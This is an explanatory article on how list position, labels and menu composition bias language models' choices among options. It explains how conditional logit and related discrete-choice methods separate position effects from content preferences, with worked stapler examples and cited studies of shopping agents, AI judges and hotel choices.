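# Position and ordering effects when AI models choose among options

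## Why a model's selection rates do not show what it prefers

Position and ordering effects are changes in an AI model's choices caused by where an option appears in a list, regardless of its content. They matter because people now let large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, make real choices for them, and because researchers count such choices and treat the totals as the model's preferences. But an option can win because of its content, because it was listed first, because it was labeled "A", because the alternatives were weak, or because it was offered more often than they were. Economists faced much the same problem with human consumers and developed discrete-choice methods, which are statistical models of how someone picks one item out of several. Researchers have since applied these methods to language models.

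### One trial

A trial consists of a prompt, a list of options and one pick. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran many such trials in a mock online shop for their paper *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They prompted the model to act as a personal shopping assistant for someone who had stated no particular requirements, and to buy one product. The model received a screenshot of eight products of the same type, such as staplers, in two rows of four, with prices, star ratings and review counts. It wrote out its reasons and then called a function that put one product in the cart. For the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 such pages per product category, each with the products in a new random order. A product's selection rate is the share of trials in which the model puts it in the cart. The researchers treat these rates as a stand-in for the market shares that would result if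 everyone delegated their shopping to that model.

Delegation on that scale is some way off, but it has begun. In a Goldman Sachs survey cited in The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026), 58% of Americans said they would use AI tools for their 2026 holiday shopping. A smaller share, 31% of consumers in a survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first.

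The same kind of trial occurs outside shopping. An AI agent that needs a weather forecast has to call an outside service. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which software retrieves a shortlist of relevant tools from a large database and pastes their names and descriptions into the prompt, and the model picks one. Where providers charge per request, each pick earns the chosen provider money. Models also rank posts in social media feeds. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had models select 10 posts out of 100 and, as the title indicates, interpreted the pattern of picks as a preference for certain kinds of content. Multiple-choice tests have the same form, but examiners interpret the pick as knowledge. AI judging also has this form. A model receives two answers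 to a question and names the better one, and developers use those verdicts to score other models and label new training data.

All these readings rest on an assumption from economics, which Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) apply to language models in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*. The assumption is that the chooser assigns each option a utility, which is the sum of a systematic part and a random part. Over many trials, the randomness should average out and leave the systematic part visible. But the systematic part can include more than preference, such as a habit of choosing the first item on the list.

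### Terms

Telling the influences apart takes a few fixed terms.

- The *choice set*, or *menu*, is the options that the model sees in one trial. Eight staplers on a page are one choice set; replace one of them with a ninth and the page is a different choice set.
- A *content preference* is the part of a choice that comes from what an option says or offers, net of its position and of the rest of the menu. A model that buys the cheapest stapler wherever it stands shows a content preference for low prices.
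- A *position effect* is the change in an option's chance of winning that comes from its place in the list, while its content stays the same. In a simulated feed that Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) built for *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, moving the same two news posts from random places to near the top raised the news share of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows from 7.6% to 40.8%.
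- A *label effect* is the change that comes from the symbol attached to an option, such as "A" or "1", as distinct from its place. A model that favours the answer marked "A" even when that answer stands last in the list shows one.
- *Availability* is whether, how often and alongside what an option appeared. A stapler that appears in 500 menus and wins 100 of them has more wins than one that appears in 50 and wins 25, yet it wins a smaller share of its chances.

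The last term, *log-odds*, means the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. If a model choosing between a red and a blue stapler picks red 75% of the time, the ratio is 0.75 to 0.25, or 3, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power 1.10 gives 3 again, and dividing 3 by 3 + 1 recovers the 75%. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and negative log-odds mean that the model picks blue more often than red.

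The conditional logit, the standard model for choices from a menu, adds influences together in log-odds and then converts the sum into probabilities, because the same influence changes a percentage less when it is near 0 or 100. Adding 1 to the log-odds of an option chosen half the time raises its rate from 50% to 73%, but the same addition raises a 95% rate only to 98%. In percentage points, the first increase is about seven times as large as the second.

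### How order gets into a language model

A language model receives the option list as part of its prompt, a single run of text, whereas a shopper can look at products in any order and go back to the first after seeing the last. The system splits the prompt into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Nearly all current models are *transformers*, networks that build an internal representation of each token over many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called *attention* takes a weighted average of the representations of the tokens that a given token can draw on, and mixes it into that token's own representation.

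Order can affect the output through two parts of this design. The *causal mask* lets each token use information only from itself and the tokens before it, so the model processes the first stapler's listing without the other seven and the eighth with all seven earlier listings in context. *Position encoding* adds information about where tokens are or how far apart they are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, examined the transformer's components and found that only these two can make the output depend on position.

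*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) removes both routes by adapting existing models so that every option starts from the same position number and no option's tokens can draw on another option's. This preserves the word order within each option but discards the order of the options. Egressy and Stühmer prove that the output is then identical for every arrangement, which is not guaranteed for an ordinary model. They also had to remove the numbering from the answers in one of their test sets, since "1, 2, 3" is itself an order.

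*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives the best-known answer to which positions gain from order. It treats the mask as a graph, with an arrow from each token to every later token that can draw on it, and follows all the routes by which an early token's content can reach a late one. If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, then after one layer the third token's representation is one third each of the first, second and third. The second layer averages again, but by now the first token makes up half of the second token's representation and a third of the third token's, so the shares become 61%, 28% and 11%. After a third layer they are 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token gains this weight through its position, whatever its content. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a network made only of attention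 layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

Position encodings commonly have the opposite effect and favour nearby text. One widespread scheme lowers a token's attention score by a fixed amount *m* for each token of distance. The team calculates that the attention accumulated over *t* layers then peaks about *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1) tokens back. With *m* at 0.5, that is about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 31 after 20. A larger *m* moves the peak closer to the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the beginning. Rotary encoding, a more common scheme, has a similar but much weaker effect.

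The team also trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query. Deeper networks did better on items near the start even when the training data favoured no position. In another well-known form of position bias, a model handles the start and end of a long text well but the middle badly. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer searching a 30-page affidavit. The small networks showed this U-shaped pattern only after training on data that favoured the first and last positions, so training data is also a cause.

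The theorem overstates the effect, because real models with dozens of layers do not put all their weight on the first token. Two papers attribute the difference to *residual connections*, which carry each token's representation past the attention step unchanged and so preserve the influence of the latest tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes these connections and cuts the average distance between predicted and measured token influence from 0.62 to 0.09 across 30 combinations of model and dataset. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports the U-shape in untrained networks with random weights. This seems to conflict with the MIT result that the U-shape depended on the data, but the two studies measure different things. Chowdhury tracks how strongly each input token affects the output, and does not claim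 that this equals success at retrieval.

When a model chooses from a menu, information that strongly influences its choice can count against the option it describes. If the first product has a poor star rating and the model weighs that rating heavily, the product would lose. The architecture gives good reason to expect some position effect but does not settle its direction. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study that infers models' values from forced choices, found that on close calls between two options, OpenAI's GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Researchers therefore have to measure the effect separately for each model.

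### The model that always takes the first item

Suppose a model choosing between the red and blue staplers always buys whichever is listed first. If the shop always lists red first, the model buys red in 100% of trials and appears to prefer red. If the shop shuffles the order, the model buys red in half the trials and appears indifferent. Both conclusions are wrong, because the model chooses only by position. The table compares this model with one that always prefers red and one that picks at random.

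| What the model does | Red's rate, red always first | Red's rate, order shuffled | First place's rate, order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first item | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Takes the red stapler | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under a fixed order, the first model can't be distinguished from one that strongly prefers red staplers. Under a shuffled order, red's selection rate makes it look as if the model chooses at random. Shuffling is worth doing because it stops the position effect from favouring either stapler on average, but the average still does not show what produced it. Finding that out requires the last column, and therefore a record of where each option stood in each trial.

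*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o, when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" whichever of the two was option A. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000, it chose the car in both. The paper averages the answers over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and interprets that split as indifference. In support, it shows that averaging improves predictions of choices that were not used in the fitting.

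This is good evidence for averaging over both orders, but weaker evidence that the model is indifferent. If being option A adds 3 to an option's log-odds, and the model's preference for the money adds 1, it will answer "A" about 98% of the time when the money is A and 88% of the time when the car is. Averaged over both orders, it chooses the money 55% of the time, compared with 73% if position and label had no effect. A strong push towards one answer can therefore hide a real preference, even after averaging. Also, "A" is both the first position and a letter, so these answers cannot show whether GPT-4o was following the position or the label.

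Selection rates also depend on what else is on the menu. A model with no preferences of any kind picks the red stapler half the time from a menu of two and an eighth of the time from a menu of eight, and a model that prefers red will still pick it less often when the menu includes something it prefers more. This raises the questions of how to use a record of menus and picks to separate content preference from position, label and availability, and what assumptions about how the model chooses this requires, such as that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu.

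## The conditional logit model

Separating the influences on a choice, given a record of menus and picks, requires a model of how those influences combine into a probability. The usual model is the conditional logit, which many papers call the multinomial logit. The standard textbook on such models is Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*.

According to *Logit*, a chapter in Train (2003), Luce derived the formula in 1959 by assuming that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Marschak showed in 1960 that the formula is consistent with maximising utility, and Marley then found a type of random noise that produces it. The economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that the formula requires this type of noise, in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which circulated as a working paper in 1972 and appeared in print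 in 1974. He shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, largely for this line of work.

### From utility to probability

The model starts from the utility introduced earlier, a systematic part plus a random part. For option *i* on the menu:

*U*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

*V*ᵢ is the systematic utility, the part the researcher can explain with recorded features such as price. *ε*ᵢ is noise. The chooser takes the option for which the sum of the two is highest.

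Psychologists such as Luce thought of choice as inherently random. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden instead treated each person's choice as fully determined and used noise to represent whatever the analyst had not observed. The mathematics is the same either way, and both interpretations are useful for language models. A model's output can be random because the software samples it, and it can look random because the researcher has left out a feature that affected the choice.

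To get probabilities, the model assumes that each noise term *ε* is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. The chance of a draw below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. The distribution's density is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, and its standard deviation is about 1.28.

Option *i* wins when every rival *j* has a noise term smaller than *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢ. Hold *ε*ᵢ at some value for the moment. Since the noise terms are independent, the chance that all the rivals fall short is the product of their separate chances. Each of those is an exponential, so the product is a single exponential with a sum in its exponent:

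exp(−exp(−*ε*ᵢ) × Σ exp(*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ)), summed over the rivals

The next step is to average this over all the values that *ε*ᵢ can take, weighting each value by its Gumbel density, exp(−*ε*ᵢ) × exp(−exp(−*ε*ᵢ)). The second factor of the density adds option *i* itself to the sum. Writing *K* for the completed sum of exp(*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ) over the whole menu, and *t* for exp(−*ε*ᵢ), the average becomes the integral of exp(−*Kt*) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/*K*. Therefore

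*P*(*i*) = 1/*K* = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*V*ⱼ)

In the conditional logit model, the probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its systematic utility divided by the sum of the exponentials of the systematic utilities of all options on the menu.

Normally distributed noise is a more familiar assumption, but it leads to an integral with no exact solution. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) described that calculation as requiring a lot of computation for four or five options and a prohibitive amount for more. Computers have since made it manageable, but Gumbel noise is still much easier to work with.

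### An example with three staplers

Suppose a red stapler has a systematic utility of 1, and a blue one and a green one have 0 each. The exponentials of these utilities are 2.718, 1 and 1, which add to 4.718. Dividing each exponential by the total gives the probabilities in the third column of the table. If the shop runs out of green staplers, the total falls to 3.718, and the last column gives the new probabilities.

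| Stapler | Systematic utility | Probability, three on offer | Probability, green removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.576 | 0.731 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.212 | 0.269 |
| Green | 0 | 0.212 | – |

Both remaining staplers become more likely to be chosen, but the ratio of red's probability to blue's is 2.718 in each column. The ratio can't change because the two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other, leaving exp(*V* for red − *V* for blue). This expression doesn't depend on the green stapler. The green stapler's 0.212 is split between the other two in proportion to their earlier probabilities, with 0.155 going to red and 0.057 to blue.

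Economists call this constant ratio the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. Luce starts from this assumption. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, point out that the conditional logit is the only probabilistic model of choice that satisfies IIA. IIA lets a researcher combine trials with different menus, because a trial that offers red, blue and green also provides information about the choice between red and blue when green is absent.

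The property follows from the assumption that the noise terms are independent, which is easy to doubt. Suppose the green stapler differs from the blue one only in colour, and the chooser likes a feature they share that the researcher did not record, such as the grip. That feature raises the noise terms for both, so removing green should increase the probability of choosing blue by more than the formula allows.

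### What cancels, and what a coefficient means

Researchers usually build *V* as a weighted sum of an option's features. For staplers it might be

*V* = *b*₁ × price + *b*₂ × star rating

The weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the coefficients, which are estimated by fitting the model. Features that aren't naturally numeric are coded as 0 or 1, so "red" is 1 for red staplers and 0 for all others. An option's position in the list can be coded the same way.

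A coefficient is how much one more unit of a feature adds to an option's log-odds against every other option on the menu. If the price coefficient is −0.2 per dollar, one extra dollar multiplies the odds by exp(−0.2), or 0.82. A stapler with a 50% chance of being chosen would then have a 45% chance.

Adding the same amount to the utility of every option on a menu leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In the example, adding 100 to all three utilities multiplies every exponential by the same number, so the probabilities stay at 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The data can therefore be used to estimate differences in utility but not its absolute level. If a model has to buy one of the staplers, its choice probabilities are the same whether the utilities are all high or all low, as long as the differences between them are the same.

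Features that are the same for every option also cancel out. If every stapler ships free, data from that shop cannot show how much the chooser values free shipping. An instruction in the prompt, such as "the user is a student", is also constant across the menu, so it cannot favour any option by itself. It can affect the choice only by changing how much some feature counts, for example by making the price coefficient more negative. To measure that change, a researcher has to estimate a separate price coefficient for prompts with the instruction.

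### Fitting the model to a record of choices

For any proposed set of coefficients, the formula gives a probability for the pick that the chooser made in each trial. The *log-likelihood* is the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities:

*L* = Σ log *P*(option picked in trial *n*), summed over all trials

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so *L* is at most zero, and it is closer to zero when the coefficients make the actual picks more probable. *Maximum likelihood* estimation chooses the coefficients that maximize *L*.

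Suppose a chooser picks the red stapler over the blue one in 73 of 100 trials, and let *b* be the utility of red minus that of blue. At *b* = 0, each pick has a probability of one half and *L* is −69.3. *L* rises to −58.3 at *b* = 1 and falls to −66.7 at *b* = 2. It peaks at *b* = 0.995, the natural logarithm of 73/27, where the predicted share of red equals the actual 73%. With many features, the peak is where the model's predicted average for each feature, such as price or star rating, equals that feature's average among the products the chooser picked.

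With several coefficients there is no such shortcut, so software starts from a guess and moves uphill in steps. This is reliable because, as McFadden notes, the log-likelihood is strictly concave. It curves downwards in every direction, like a dome, and so has at most one peak. A search that reaches a flat point has found the best answer, wherever it began. (The features do have to vary separately. If the dearer stapler always has the better rating by the same proportion, the data cannot divide the credit between price and rating.)

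The estimates are more precise when the log-likelihood curves more sharply around its peak. For a choice between two options, each trial adds to this curvature in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of picking one of them. That product is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.02 for a 98–2 split, so an evenly split choice provides roughly 13 times as much information as a near-certain one.

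Sometimes the log-likelihood has no peak. If the chooser had picked red in all 100 trials, every increase in *b* would raise the log-likelihood a little further, and the software would keep increasing its estimate without reaching a maximum. Statisticians call this *separation*. It occurs whenever one variable predicts every choice, and it is more common with language models than with people because models can be perfectly consistent.

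### The scale problem

Suppose another chooser has the same systematic utilities for the three staplers, 1, 0 and 0, but noise twice as large. Only the gaps in utility relative to the noise affect what it picks, so its choice probabilities are the same as those of a chooser with standard noise and utilities of 0.5, 0 and 0. It picks red with probability 0.452 instead of 0.576. A researcher who fits a conditional logit will estimate 0.5 for red, and may wrongly conclude that this chooser likes red half as much as the other one does.

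That conclusion does not follow, because a weaker preference and a noisier choice produce the same data. Utility has no natural unit, so the model fixes the size of the noise by convention, usually at that of the standard Gumbel distribution. Every estimated coefficient is then the underlying weight multiplied by a *scale* factor, which is larger when the noise is smaller. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, warns that the scale still exists even though it cannot be identified. The options approach equal probability as the noise grows without limit, while the probability of choosing the one with the highest systematic utility approaches one as the noise shrinks towards zero.

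Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe the same problem among human consumers. People whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the researcher's model have small coefficients on everything inside it. Hess and Train argue that researchers cannot separate differences in scale from differences in taste with such data, and they criticise a large body of published work that claims to have done so.

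Dividing one coefficient by another from the same fit cancels the scale, which multiplies both. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the *willingness to pay* for that feature, which is the price increase that would exactly offset the utility gained from it.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, calculated such amounts for language models acting as travel assistants. They took six features and five prices from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, generated all 480 possible rooms, and paired them at random into 240 choices. The features were the view, floor, hotel club access, minibar contents, a guest smartphone and free cancellation. Each model had to choose for the user and answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a separate conditional logit to each model's answers, with a constant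 to account for any tendency to favour one of the two positions.

| Model | Coefficient on club access | Coefficient on price | Willingness to pay for club access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.94 | −1.17 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | −3.12 | HK$1,349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.94 | −13.25 | HK$849 |

In the first column of numbers, Gemini's coefficient for club access is five times as large as Llama's, but its price coefficient is about 11 times as large. The money value of club access implied by Gemini's choices is therefore less than half that implied by Llama's. Most of Gemini's other coefficients are larger too, which is consistent with choices that follow the listed features closely. The *pseudo-R²*, a measure of fit, supports this. It compares the fitted model's log-likelihood with that of a model that contains no features, and runs from 0, where the features explain nothing,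 towards 1. It averaged 0.92 for Gemini and 0.63 for Llama.

Converting to money takes one more step because the researchers had divided each feature by its standard deviation. The standard deviation is about HK$566 for price and 0.5 for club access, which half the rooms had, so going from no access to access is a change of two standard deviations. Llama's willingness to pay for club access is therefore 1.94/1.17 × 2 × HK$566, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

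Ratios of coefficients can also be compared between models and people. The human guests' choices implied a value of HK$437 for club access, and all three models overvalue it by that standard. The raw coefficients could not have shown this, because nobody knows how the noise in the guests' choices compares with the noise in Gemini's.

The language models ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give its highest-scoring answer every time. Reusens and colleagues therefore attribute the noise to variation across the 240 choices that the logit model's listed features do not capture, rather than to randomness in repeated answers. McFadden interpreted noise in human choices the same way. If Llama favoured the harbour view only on high floors, for example, a formula that adds up view and floor would miss this, and the resulting errors would count as noise.

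Even after the scale is divided out, the amounts depend on the prompt's wording as well as on the model. The original prompt described club access at some length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers deleted that description, Llama's willingness to pay fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

Ratios also become erratic when the divisor is close to zero. When Gemini was told that the user's company was paying for everything, its estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562 a night, though no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. Its amounts for all six features rose at least 26-fold, as they would if their shared divisor, the price coefficient, had shrunk almost to zero. Price had probably almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices, and the HK$92,562 figure itself means little. When the user was instead a student on a tight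 budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. Because of this separation, the researchers could not estimate any amounts.

### Why sampling one token is a conditional logit

Gumbel noise is a convenient assumption for human choosers, but for language models it is exactly right in at least one case. Buchanan and Foster (July 2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that when a model answers with a single sampled token, its choice follows the conditional logit.

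The result depends on how the software turns a model's calculations into text. After processing the prompt, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. (Machine-learning researchers call these scores *logits*, a separate use of the word.) The software divides each score *u* by the temperature *τ*, takes exponentials and divides by their sum:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ/*τ*)

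This is the conditional logit formula with *u*/*τ* in place of *V*. Sampling from these probabilities is equivalent, by the same derivation, to adding *τ* times a standard Gumbel draw to each score and taking the highest total. The scores are the systematic utilities, and the temperature is the scale of the noise. If the tokens for the red, blue and green staplers have scores of 1, 0 and 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability, the model picks red with a probability of 0.787 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.576 at 1 and 0.452 at 2.

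Open-weight models require much less estimation, because anyone can inspect their internal calculations. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and ended the prompt with "I choose Option". For the seven open-weight models, they read the scores for "A" and "B" directly. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. Estimating the log-odds of an evenly balanced pair by sampling, with a standard error of 0.05, would take about 1,600 answers.

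Strictly speaking, the menu here is the whole vocabulary, and Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens that were neither label. This doesn't affect the comparison of the two portfolios within a single prompt, because the constant-ratio property means that discarding the other tokens and rescaling leaves the odds of "A" against "B" unchanged.

The equivalence is a theorem about the sampling rule, so it holds for any scores, including those of a model that always answers "A". It does not show that the scores reflect a preference between portfolios. To conclude that they do, Buchanan and Foster have to assume that, once any bias towards one label is removed, the scores depend on return and risk through the same coefficients in every prompt. Their two-part formula fits closely, accounting for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score differences,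 but this fit is an empirical finding rather than a theorem.

Knowing the temperature does not make coefficients comparable between models. All twelve models ran at a temperature of 1, but one extra percentage point of expected return, with the risk term held fixed, adds 0.039 to an option's score in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.482 in Gemma 4 31B, a 38-fold difference. Dividing the risk coefficient by the return coefficient gives a measure of risk aversion that varies less than fourfold across the twelve. By that measure, the Llama model is about twice as risk-averse as the Gemma model, although its raw risk coefficient is far smaller.

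### Where the equivalence stops

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, including the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested. Each token of the reasoning is a random draw, and the scores for the final answer depend on what the model has written. The overall probability of picking an option is therefore an average over all the texts the model might have produced, and an average of conditional logits is generally not a conditional logit.

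Suppose a model reasons about price half the time, giving the red, blue and green staplers scores of 3, 0 and 0. The other half of the time it reasons about durability, and the scores are 0, 0 and 3. Overall, it chooses red 48% of the time, blue 5% and green 48%, so red is 10.5 times as likely as blue. If the green stapler is removed and the other scores stay the same, the model chooses red 95% of the time after reasoning about price and 50% after reasoning about durability, or 73% overall. The ratio of red to blue falls to 2.7. The overall probabilities violate IIA even though the probabilities after each kind of reasoning satisfy it.

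Economists call such an average a *mixed logit*. Hess and Train cite a proof that mixed logits can approximate any choice model to any degree of accuracy, so knowing that a reasoning model's choices follow a mixed logit rules out almost no pattern of choices. Buchanan and Foster studied only models that answer without reasoning and leave open whether the preferences they measured would persist if the models reasoned first.

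Companies that sell access to closed models usually hide the scores. The formula may still describe how such a model samples its answer, but a researcher has to estimate the scores from repeated answers by maximum likelihood, as with human subjects. Buchanan and Foster put each of their estimation prompts to the closed models 20 times. If a model is evenly split, a percentage based on 20 answers has a standard error of 11 points, so the precision comes from combining hundreds of menus. Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens before the draw, which gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero, and the formula can't produce that from finite scores. If the temperature is also unknown, a researcher can't tell strong preferences at a high temperature from weak ones at a low temperature, although ratios of coefficients are still usable.

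The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the menu, because it takes the scores from one prompt as given. Removing the green stapler from a shop page changes the prompt, so the model recalculates all its scores, including those for red and blue. The ratio of red to blue stays at 2.718 only if the difference between their scores stays the same. The sampling rule doesn't require this, and the difference often changed when Buchanan and Foster added a plainly inferior third portfolio to their pairs.

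## Separating position from content

The conditional logit separates position from content in the same way that it separates price from star rating. The researcher records where each option stood, gives each place in the list its own coefficient and estimates all the coefficients together. The systematic utility of option *i* in place *k* becomes

*V* = *c*ᵢ + *g*ₖ

Here *c*ᵢ is the content term, which depends only on the option, and *g*ₖ is the position term, which depends only on where the option appears. Since only differences in utility affect the choice, one position term (often the last) is set to zero. A page of eight staplers therefore has seven position terms to estimate.

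### What identifies a position term

If the red stapler is always listed first and the blue one second, the results show only the combined effect of the red stapler's content and its position. To separate the two effects, the same content has to appear in different positions.

The simplest way is to show each pair in both orders, but this is not strictly necessary. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove the exact condition for pairs. Suppose a model sees three pairs of staplers, each in one order only:

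- red first, blue second: red wins 82% of the time (log-odds of 1.5)
- blue first, green second: blue wins 73% (1.0)
- green first, red second: green wins 62% (0.5)

The content advantages of red over blue, blue over green and green over red must add up to zero, because the three comparisons form a circle. The three log-odds add up to 3.0, and each includes the effect of being first once, so that effect must be 1.0. Subtracting it leaves content advantages of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the shop had only compared red, in first place, with the other two, it could not have found the position term, because those comparisons don't form a circle.

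The circle works only if content and position add up in log-odds and being first has the same effect in all three pairs. Showing each pair in both orders depends less on those assumptions and takes only twice as many calls.

### A worked example

Suppose a model picks the red stapler over the blue one 90% of the time when red stands first and 40% of the time when red stands second. These rates are log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41. With *c* for red's content advantage and *g* for the advantage of first place over second,

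*c* + *g* = 2.20

*c* − *g* = −0.41

Half the sum of the two log-odds gives *c* = 0.90, and half the difference gives *g* = 1.30. Red's probability with position removed is exp(0.90) / (exp(0.90) + 1), or 71%.

If a shop shuffles its page and every customer delegates to this model, red will get 65% of the sales, the plain average of 90% and 40%. The 71% estimates how strongly the model prefers red, so it is more useful for studying preferences. It is also less robust, because it assumes two equally good places, which no real list has. Two coefficients can fit any two rates perfectly, so testing the additive formula requires more than this one pair of options. Buchanan and Foster found that position changed choices mostly when the two options were close in utility.

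### Why averaging pulls a preference towards one half

First and second place shift red's log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, but the shifts are unequal in percentages. First place raises red from 71% to 90%, a gain of 19 points, while second place lowers it to 40%, a loss of 31. The gain is smaller because 71% is closer to 100% than to 0%. The average of the two positions is therefore 65%, which is 6 points too low. If the position effect were much larger, red would win nearly always in first place and nearly never in second, and the average would be close to 50% however strong the model's preference for red.

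Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this shrinkage in *OSCAR*. Let *D* be the share of picks that go to the option listed first minus the share that go to the option listed second, when the two are equally good. For nearly even choices, averaging over both orders multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − *D*². In the stapler example, the model would pick the first of two equally good staplers 79% of the time, so *D* is 0.57 and the factor is 0.67. Red's log-odds shrink from 0.90 to 0.60, which is again a probability of about 65%.

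They also checked the effect in real AI judges, using each judge's *sensitivity*, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality. Among 15 judges, averaging over both orders left the typical sensitivity at 93% of its position-adjusted value, but Llama 4 Scout's at only 54%. Averaging therefore lowers sensitivity a little for most of these judges and a lot for a few, and identifying those few requires estimating the position effect. Adding a position term also reduced the error in predicting unseen verdicts by 14–23% on four datasets.

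Averaging is nevertheless common. *Who can we trust?* (2026) averages the two orders before fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which is the conditional logit for pairs. Cai and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model generally can't fit such averages exactly, because they no longer add up in log-odds. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), which asks models to choose between possible improvements to an AI assistant, counts a pair as a tie if the two orders give different winners. The paper acknowledges that this pulls the scores of position-sensitive models towards 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on nearly half of the decisive pairs, while GPT-5.6 Terra hardly ever did, so Claude's scores would be closer to 50% even if the two models had identical preferences.

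For a single pair, the shrinkage never changes which option comes out ahead, but it can mislead researchers when they compare averages across models or groups of options. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, simulated a judge that accepts or rejects 30 items in each batch. The items formed two groups with the same average quality on the log-odds scale, but quality varied much more in one group. The average acceptance rate favoured the more varied group in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and in 98% with 150. The curve that turns log-odds into percentages also caused this error, and more data made the wrong answer more certain. A fitted logit-type model favoured each group about half the time, as it should.

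### Which orders to show

Researchers have several ways of moving options around. Besides places, they may want to balance *neighbours*, meaning which option comes directly before which.

| Design | Orders needed for eight options | Are places balanced? | Are neighbours balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping a pair | Two, but only for menus of two | Exactly | Exactly |
| Cyclic rotation | 8 | Exactly | No |
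| Williams square | 8 | Exactly | Exactly |
| Random shuffling | Any number | On average | On average |
| All permutations | 40,320 | Exactly | Exactly |

*Cyclic rotation* moves the first option to the end and repeats this until every option has appeared in every position. Four options give the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option appears once in each position, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, and C never does. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) uses this design on a test of social bias with three answer options. A single fixed order would have misstated the model's overall rate of declining to answer by only 0.21 percentage points. But the model switched between answering and declining on 7.8% of the questions when only the order of the options changed. A small effect on the overall rate can therefore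 hide many changes in individual answers.

An option's neighbours can also affect how a model judges it. Li and Ding had Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject 30 research proposals in each of 200 shuffled batches. It accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. This result doesn't apply directly to a shopping agent that makes a single pick, because the agent doesn't accept or reject each option in turn. But a decent stapler might still look worse right after an excellent one. Under rotation, it would follow the same excellent stapler in seven of eight orders, and the analysis would count that disadvantage as an effect of the decent stapler's content.

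A *Williams square* fixes this with no extra calls. For four options, the orders are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, so each letter appears once in each position and directly follows every other letter once. According to *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017), an even number of options needs one square and an odd number needs two. In Li and Ding's simulations with six items, using these squares identified the best item 1 to 3 percentage points more often than random shuffling did when the judge treated positions very differently, but made no detectable difference otherwise. The squares also hardly helped once the analysis included terms for position and previous verdicts.

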